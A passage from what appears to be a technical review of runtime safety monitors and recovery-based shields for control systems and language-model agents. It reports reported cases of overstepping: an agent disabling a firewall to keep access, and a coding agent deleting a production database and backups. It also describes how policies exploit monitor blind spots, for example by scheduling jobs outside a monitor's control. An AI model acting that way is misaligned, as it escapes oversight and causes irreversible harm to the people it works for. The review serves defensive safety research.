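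Miller and colleagues measured this cost in simulations of vehicles following a leader. They compared a lookahead monitor, which calculates all the states the untrusted controller might reach, with a switching rule that they trained by reinforcement learning. Neither allowed a violation in 100 random runs of each scenario, but they differed in how much of the time they let the untrusted controller act:

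| Scenario | Lookahead monitor | Learned switching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a straight road | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle on a curved path | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Curved path with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft among buildings | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four vehicles following one leader | 53.8% | 46.8% |

The straight-road result is the most relevant here because the straight road is the only scenario where the lookahead monitor used a recoverable set. In the other scenarios, the monitor checked only for unsafe states because the recoverable set was too hard to calculate.

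A smaller set of tests, with three starting positions for most scenarios, did produce violations, but only on the straight road and not in the aircraft tests. The lookahead monitor allowed a violation from one starting position, and a simpler version that relies on simulation allowed them from two. Miller and colleagues attribute the violations to the known weakness of lookahead. But they also write that the straight-road monitors used a recoverable set, which should have prevented any violation if the car started inside it. All the violations came from nonstandard starting positions, so the car may have started outside the set, where the proof doesn't apply. These tests are therefore weak evidence against plain lookahead, although the three-state example proves that it can fail.

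The learned rule stayed safe in all these tests, and for the aircraft it needed less than 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 180 for the lookahead monitor. The evidence for its safety comes mainly from testing. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for violations makes the best possible switching rule safe, but training may not find that rule, so they chose among the trained versions that had stayed safe in tests. They also trained the rule with one untrusted controller, and another policy might behave differently in the states the rule allows.

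### Approximating the set

The deletion procedure has to list every state, which is rarely possible for physical systems. A pole balancing on a cart has four variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed). If the designer divides each into 100 values, there are 100 million states. The hopping robot in Goodall and Belardinelli's tests has 11 variables, which would give 10²² states if divided the same way. Designers therefore describe the set with a function or check individual states as they come up.

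A *control barrier function*, h, gives each state x a number that is negative if the state is unsafe. From any state where h isn't negative, at least one action u must also satisfy

$$h(x_{\text{next}})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,h(x)$$

where $x_{\text{next}}$ is the state that u leads to and α is a constant above 0 and at most 1. The right-hand side can't be negative, so this action leads to another state where h isn't negative. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form a set that some controller can keep the system inside forever. The constant α limits how quickly that controller uses up the safety margin. With α = 0.1, for example, a state with h = 10 must have an action that leaves h at 9 or more. As Tan and colleagues point out, such a function removes the need to reason about long horizons.

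For the braking car, a suitable function is the distance to the obstacle, d, minus the distance the car needs to stop:

$$h(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Full braking reduces both terms by the same amount, so h stays constant and the condition holds. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second each second, and is 65 metres from the obstacle. Coasting for one second would leave it 45 metres away and needing 40 to stop, so h would be 5 and the monitor allows it. Coasting for another second would leave only 25 metres, so h would be −15. The monitor therefore blocks the second coast and brakes, and the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle.

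The monitor looks only one second ahead but still prevents the crash. It also works for a faster car, because the stopping distance in its formula grows with speed. A lookahead monitor with the same horizon would have let the car go on until a crash was unavoidable.

For most systems, nobody knows such a formula, so Tan and colleagues get h by subtracting a cut-off from their learned value function. They judge the result by its *validity*, the share of sampled states where it meets the two conditions, and its *coverage*, the share of states that it accepts. Coverage matters because a function that rejects every state is perfectly valid but useless.

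In their pole-balancing experiments, limiting the network's output to the range of possible values raised validity to 75% but lowered coverage from 77% to 48%. When the researchers also trained the network to give known unsafe states a value of zero, validity rose to nearly 100%.

All the networks produced policies that balanced the pole about equally well, so the usual measure of success couldn't be used to pick a good monitor. When the proposed actions were random, even the best monitor failed to keep the system safe in at least one of 100 runs. In further tests on three simulated walking robots, monitors that learned only from random actions did best on two. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because a monitor has to recognise danger in the states that the policy it monitors will visit. A record of expert behavior contains few of the states that a reckless policy would reach.

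*Model predictive shielding* checks each action by simulation instead of calculating the set in advance. When the policy proposes an action, the monitor simulates that action and then the backup controller taking over. It allows the action if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a small region where a simple controller can hold the system indefinitely. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) gives the example of a driving robot, whose state is recoverable if it can brake safely to a stop.

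A model predictive shield blocks an action if its simulation ends before the backup controller reaches the holding region. Simulating too few steps therefore makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe. An ordinary lookahead monitor, by contrast, allows a harmful action if the harm comes after the last step it checks.

One simulation isn't enough if random disturbances affect the system, so Li and Bastani simulate the backup controller many times and fit a box around the states it reaches at each step. The monitor requires every box to lie within the safe states and the last one to lie within the holding region. They tested this on a pole-balancing task and two tasks in which a particle moves among obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each. Their shield kept the system safe in every run. The learned policy alone was often unsafe, and the ordinary version of the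 shield was only slightly safer. In the hardest task, their shield reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

The perfect record is probably due more to a cautious backup controller than to the statistical guarantee. According to Li and Bastani's formula, 1,500 simulations of a system with four variables guarantee with 99% confidence only that a box covers at least 84% of the possible outcomes at one step. They also reused boxes from a single starting state to save time, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee.

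Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield replaces the repeated simulations with formulas. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty for each prediction, to learn how the system moves. The shield predicts the state after the proposed action and after each of up to N further steps under the backup controller, and surrounds each predicted state with a region that should contain the true one. It allows the action if all these regions are safe and the last lies within a set where the backup controller can keep the system. Where the model has little data, its uncertainty is wide and the regions are large, so the shield tends to block the action.

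By the end of training, this shield kept all ten test environments safe. In seven of them, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that never broke the safety rule, though two were ties and some differences were well within the margin of error. The two model predictive shields in the comparison also had an easier problem, with known dynamics and no noise.

In one obstacle course, the recovery-based shield earned an average reward of 22.9. A method that only penalizes violations during training earned 34.2, but none of its runs were safe. When the task was to move a cart at a target speed while balancing a pole, the shield earned 30.7, while a method that was safe in 98% of runs earned 152.

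Some violations occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. The learned policies were still unsafe when run without the shield, so a designer can't remove it after training.

### Recovery for language-model agents

For some office tasks, the backup controller can do nothing. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that must not email personal data to unapproved recipients or transfer more than a fixed amount to anyone in one day. Blocking an action can't break either rule, so every state in which the agent has kept the rules so far is recoverable. A monitor that looks one step ahead is enough if it remembers the relevant facts and judges them correctly. This is why a monitor can wait to intervene until the office agent tries to send confidential text.

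Ray's result covers only the agent's outward actions, not the delays or retries that blocking causes. Doing nothing isn't a safe backup when the situation can get worse by itself, as with a pan left on a hot stove or a large payment about to leave a bank account.

Some monitors for such situations still have no backup controller. *SiLR* (2026) describes one that checks a language model's commands to a power grid by simulating each for a single step. Each check takes a constant amount of computation, but without a backup controller or a longer lookahead, the monitor cannot directly detect that an overload has become unavoidable.

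Pandya and colleagues built a guardrail for language-model agents that learns both when to intervene and what to do instead. They call it ReGuard, and it is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that they trained further by reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a margin ℓ(s) that measures how far state s is from failure and is negative once the system has failed. From the text available to the agent, z, the guardrail estimates the value

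$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

For each policy π, the minimum is the closest the run ever comes to failure. The maximum selects the policy that stays furthest from failure. If V isn't negative, some policy can avoid failure forever, so the states where V isn't negative form the largest safe set over all controllers, here estimated from text.

To judge individual actions, the guardrail learns a score Q for taking action a, which leads to state s′ and new text z′:

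$$Q(z,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\,\min\Bigl\{\ell(s'),\,\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Bigr\}$$

An action's score depends on the margin immediately afterwards and on the best the guardrail can do from there. If the score is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the highest-scoring action, so the same scoring function serves as both the monitor and the fallback policy.

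The discount factor γ makes training stable, but it also makes distant failures harder to detect. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. With γ = 0.99, a failure more than 69 steps away would get a positive score, so even a perfectly trained guardrail would miss it. Setting γ closer to 1 would let the guardrail detect failures further away.

A language model generates its actions one token at a time, so the guardrail scores each token as a separate action. Pandya and colleagues explain in the 2025 version of the paper that they restrict training to tokens to which the original model assigns high probability, because otherwise the guardrail would probably learn to produce gibberish.

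They first tested the guardrail in a simulation where a model steers a car around obstacles using only a written description of the scene. In this comparison, each system steered the whole time:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
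| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier and had no special training for this task, so newer ones may do better.

The monitor was almost always right about whether *some* policy could still avoid a crash, but it was much worse at predicting whether its own fallback policy could. It identified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the fallback policy failed to recover. The monitor had learned roughly the set of all states from which at least one policy could avoid a crash, but its fallback policy wasn't good enough to recover from every state in that set.

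Pandya and colleagues then let three Llama models drive, with guardrails that intervened only when they detected danger. ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three models, although the team had built it from the smallest one and didn't retrain it for the others. For comparison, they trained LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car can't do.

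Giving the LlamaGuard monitor a fallback policy barely improved the success rate. One such policy had reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole time, but the monitor often switched to it only when a crash was already unavoidable. Even a good backup controller therefore needs a monitor that leaves it enough time to act.

The second task was online shopping. The agent has to bring a cart below a budget of $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. One cart contained seven items priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. Llama-3.1-8B first removed the $68.50 and $23.95 items, after which it could still have met the budget. Then it removed the $14.47 item, which left four items in the cart and two removals. The two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together, so the final cart would exceed the budget by at least 99 cents. The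 model ended with a cart worth $118.98.

From the same starting point, ReGuard reached $40.94. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight test carts, while the three Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably, but the example shows how an ordinary-looking step can make failure unavoidable in a digital task too.

In the third task, the guardrail could only give written advice to another language model that played a human driver. Pandya and colleagues told the guardrail which way the car should turn, so the task tested only whether it could persuade the driver. With a normal driver, the advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%, even though the guardrail intervened in 72.4% of steps. A backup controller that can't act directly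 may fail to bring the system back to safety even when it has the right action.

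## What a recoverability guarantee depends on

The proof that a recoverable set keeps a system safe holds for every policy, but it applies to the real system only if the monitor's model is right, the monitor can observe the state, someone has listed the unsafe states, the monitor keeps its power to block actions, and the backup controller works. If one of these assumptions fails, the monitor has a blind spot, and searching for reward can lead the policy into it.

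### The model must be right

To allow for prediction errors, Thomas and colleagues consider a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. They call the model *calibrated* if the set contains the true next state for every state and action. The planner can then prepare for the worst state in the set without knowing which one is true.

Let $\hat T(s,a)$ be the predicted set, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward, including the penalty for unsafe states. The pessimistic value of an action satisfies

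$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\;\max_{a'}\;\underline{Q}(s',a')$$

The minimum selects the worst state in the set, and the maximum selects the best action from there. Because the set contains the true next state, the pessimistic value is never higher than the true value. If the penalty is large enough, every action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state has a true value below r_min/(1−γ), the lowest return an agent can get by staying safe forever. An action whose pessimistic value reaches this level must therefore be safe.

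Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the level is 0. For one action, the model predicts two possible next states, with values 40 and 35. The pessimistic value is about 35, so the action is safe. For another action, the possible next states have values 60, 50 and −20. Their average is 30, but the pessimistic value is about −19, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the action is safe.

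The guarantee weakens far from the training data. The model has little data on unfamiliar states, so it has to predict a large set of next states to guarantee that the true one is included. A large set will probably contain at least one very bad state, which determines the value. If no action's value reaches the required level, the theorem can't be used to identify a safe action. Thomas and colleagues expect the guarantee to be useful mainly in states like those the agent has already visited, so a monitor built on it should intervene before the system reaches unfamiliar states.

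The practical algorithm doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It uses several neural networks, and nothing ensures that at least one of them predicts the true next state. It also averages the networks' predictions, because taking the minimum was too cautious and made exploration harder. In the example above, averaging would make the second action look attractive. A capable policy benefits from such errors without detecting them, because searching for high predicted value favors actions whose value the model overestimates.

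Random disturbances limit the guarantee even when the model is right. Li and Bastani prove that if the system can probably recover now, it can probably still recover after the next step. This doesn't make an endless run safe, and they note that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions, because any step may bring a disturbance large enough to push the system out of the safe states. A designer can limit the risk over a stated number of steps, or show that disturbances have a maximum size and compute a recoverable set that withstands it. Li and Bastani achieved their perfect safety record in the easier case, where disturbances have a maximum size, which was 0.01 in either direction in their experiments.

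Rare disturbances matter more if the policy stays at the edge of the recoverable set, like a hurried driver who leaves only the minimum braking distance. Li and Bastani's backup controller adds a margin by planning its route inside a smaller region than the true safe one, which leaves room for disturbances.

### The monitor must be able to observe the state

Suppose an office agent opens a file that may contain customer data, and the monitor can't determine whether it does. If the monitor assumes the more likely case, it will sometimes be wrong, and a policy can earn reward from those errors. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, avoid guessing by tracking every state the system might be in.

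Their shield starts with the set of possible initial states. After each action, it computes which states could follow from any in the set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if, whatever the next observation is, some policy can stay safe from every state that remains possible. In the office example, the shield blocks an external email because the file might contain customer data. If a reliable scan finds none, the shield rules out that possibility and allows the email.

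Under this rule, a policy gains nothing by keeping the monitor uncertain, because the monitor usually permits fewer actions when it considers more states possible. The rule ignores probabilities, so a state with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 90% chance. As with Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the designer has to know every transition that can occur, because omitting one can break the guarantee.

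Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six small grid environments where the agent had incomplete information. Across 5,000 training runs, an unshielded agent broke the safety rules 3,153 times on average, and a shielded agent never did. Without a shield, giving the agent the set of possible states did not make it safe.

The researchers also removed the shield after 1,000 runs. When they removed it suddenly, the agent committed 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, compared with 27 and 5 when they applied it with a gradually falling probability. Gradual removal may have worked better because it lets the agent experience some penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still prevents most of them. The agent was still not perfectly safe, so the guarantee held only while the shield was in use.

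The shield doesn't lead the agent towards its goal. In one environment, the agent had to escape from a faster robot. When it acted randomly, it reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield barely improved learning. The method may also need a lot of computation in larger systems, since even 20 states can form more than a million sets. For an agent with open-ended access to software, nobody can write down all the states and transitions.

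### Someone must list the unsafe states

Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can say which states are unsafe, such as a robot hitting an object or a patient's blood sugar rising too high. Unsafe states are harder to specify for software agents, which can change files, access rights and public information. Whether a change is harmful may depend on who relies on the old version and what they have done since.

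*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives an example from a database. An agent creates a table, someone else adds a row to it, and the agent then undoes its work by deleting the table. The database looks the same as it did at the start, but the other person's row is gone. A monitor that only requires the agent to restore the original database will count this as a success.

Looking further ahead can't help with a harm that nobody specified. The monitor compares predicted states with the designer's list, so even a perfect forecast over an endless horizon gives no warning if the harmful state isn't on that list. The recoverable set may include that state. Nothing then stops a policy from going there if it earns more reward, and training will reinforce the behavior.

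One repair is to require evidence that an action is harmless instead of evidence that it is harmful. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from those with no effect to those that nobody can reverse. Their classifier treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible, so the agent can't make it without authorisation. An exception has to describe a specific harmless form of the call. For example, beginning with SELECT isn't enough to exempt a database command, because a SELECT command normally reads data but may call a function that changes something. This default delays unfamiliar actions that a monitor with a list of forbidden actions would let through.

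The classes are hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The review wasn't independent, so it can't show which labels were right. But it shows how much the labels depend on assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it.

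### The veto must last

Ray's argument that one step of lookahead is enough for some office rules depends on the monitor still being able to block the email when the agent tries to send it. Suppose the agent creates a scheduled job that will run overnight. Creating the job sends nothing outside the company, so it breaks no rule about external messages. But if the job's messages don't pass through the monitor, the monitor can no longer block them.

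*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with administrator access that disables a firewall to keep its connection open. When the researchers remove the tool it used, the agent opens only the ports it needs. Lasting access helps with many tasks, so an agent can do this without being hostile. A policy that plans far ahead has more to gain from avoiding interruptions, so it may favor such actions even if nobody rewards them directly.

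The designer can protect the veto by adding a state flag that records whether the monitor can still observe and block everything the agent has set in motion. Any state in which it can't counts as unsafe, even if no data has leaked. If the scheduled job would run outside the monitor's control, scheduling it leads to an unsafe state in one step, so a monitor with a horizon of 1 can block it. If the job would run under the same monitor, the agent can schedule it.

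This repair works only if the designer recognises the actions that could take activity outside the monitor's control, such as creating accounts, issuing access keys, starting other agents and changing the monitor's settings. The designer can prevent some of these actions by keeping the monitor and its records on a system the agent has no permission to change.

### The backup must work

A car can brake before it reaches an obstacle, but an office agent can't undo the effects of an email that someone has already read. If the monitor overestimates what its backup controller can do, a policy can earn reward by entering states from which that controller can't recover.

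Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a complete record of that state. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have permission to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup of customer records can satisfy the first two requirements after a deletion, but it can't undo a disclosure. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always roll back the agent's own context, but may be able to reverse only part of what it did to the outside world.

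A backup can also be lost along with what it protects. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call deleted both and that the outage lasted 30 hours. A monitor that had allowed this call because backups existed would have relied on backups that the same call deleted. The designer should therefore keep backups beyond the agent's reach and treat their loss as unsafe.

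Restoring a snapshot can cause new harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an edit to a file after another person had changed it. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method, which merged the versions, removed only the unwanted edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. A recovery method also has to match the software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor.

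Rolling back the agent itself is risky because its earlier actions may already have taken effect. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that language-model agents produce different tool calls after a restore, so a system that looks for exact duplicates may accept the same request twice. *ACRFence* therefore uses another language model to compare each irreversible call with those already recorded. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a restored agent could resend a payment or renew a revoked permission. The monitor should therefore check a rollback as it would any other action. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide a rollback mechanism.

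### Changing what the agent can do

Some measures make harm easier to prevent without a full model of the system. Snapshots can enlarge the recoverable set by adding a way back to an earlier state. In the earlier five-state example, neither C nor D was recoverable. If the backup controller can restore a snapshot of A when the system is in D, both become recoverable, since C leads to D. *Parallax* (2026) takes snapshots before destructive local actions, such as deleting a file or changing a database. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems.

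Requiring approval for irreversible actions can shorten the necessary horizon to one step. If the backup controller can undo every action that doesn't need approval before it causes harm, none of those actions can take the system out of the recoverable set. The monitor then only has to detect an irreversible action when the agent proposes it.

The drawback is more work for the people who approve actions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent had read any data, the rules treated calls that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination was on an approved list. In all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a specific action, the rules would have paused that action. A simpler rule based on reading and writing would have paused it in 18. The researchers' rules would have paused the other 11 because they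 treated web requests as a possible way to leak data.

In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. The simpler rule would have triggered 1,895. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have needed no approval. The replay couldn't measure whether people would read so many requests carefully.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to make the decision instead. For each tool that can change something, a person writes down what would reverse its effect and how completely. POLAR uses these entries to look for a way to undo the proposed call, and scores the result from 0 to 1 based on its weakest step. It blocks the call if the score is below 0.8. A booking that the agent can cancel for a small fee might pass, but an external side effect always scores 0.

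In customer-service tests, POLAR improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest airline score without a guardrail, but with POLAR its score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Scores may have fallen because some legitimate tasks require actions that nobody can fully undo, though the experiments don't establish this. The scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

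Narrow permissions remove some routes to harm. If the office agent can't send anything outside the company, even a worst-case monitor can let it read a confidential file. But the backup controller needs any permissions that recovery requires. If it can't withdraw access to a document, for example, it can't correct a mistaken share.

SafeMCP changes the agent's permissions during the task. It runs on a server that provides tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to other software. When the agent requests a tool call, a trained language model predicts the resulting state and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but an available tool could cause a failure. SafeMCP hides the dangerous tools before the agent chooses its next action. It also blocks the current call if the predicted state is unsafe.

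The formal definition of an unsafe state includes states from which failure is certain, so the aim is close to keeping the agent in a recoverable set. But the paper's proof that a safe tool always remains doesn't hold when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose every available tool has a 50% chance of causing failure. The state doesn't count as unsafe because failure isn't certain, yet no tool is safe to allow. In practice, the monitor also depends on a learned model, which can make the same kinds of forecasting errors as other guardrails.

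Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with accidental risks, and PowerSeeking Bench, which has 112 prompts that tempt agents to gain more access than they need:

| Test and agent | Safety without SafeMCP | Safety with SafeMCP | Useful results without | Useful results with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu, GPT-4o | 42% | 99% | 25% | 22% |
| ToolEmu, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 94% | 54% | 42% |
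| PowerSeeking Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 92% | 17% | 35% |
| PowerSeeking Bench, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 88% | 13% | 19% |

On PowerSeeking Bench, hiding dangerous tools also made the agents more useful, perhaps because it led them to a permitted way of doing the task. On AgentHarm, SafeMCP reduced GPT-4o's score on harmful tasks from 0.51 to 0.17 and its score on harmless ones from 0.79 to 0.76. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 reduced the harmful score to 0.02 but also lowered the harmless score to 0.60.

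SafeMCP's training data used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, so its results on those two benchmarks may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar tools. On Agent-SafetyBench, which wasn't part of its training, it raised GPT-4o's safety score from 31.2% to 77.6%. The main tests used older models that hadn't been trained against SafeMCP, so they don't show how it would perform against a policy that had adapted to it.

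In one test, SafeMCP did not detect that a guest search had returned an ambiguous result, so it left the email tool available. It then blocked an email that would have sent private access records to the wrong person. This second check worked because the email request went through the SafeMCP server. If the agent had sent the email by another route, neither check would have applied.
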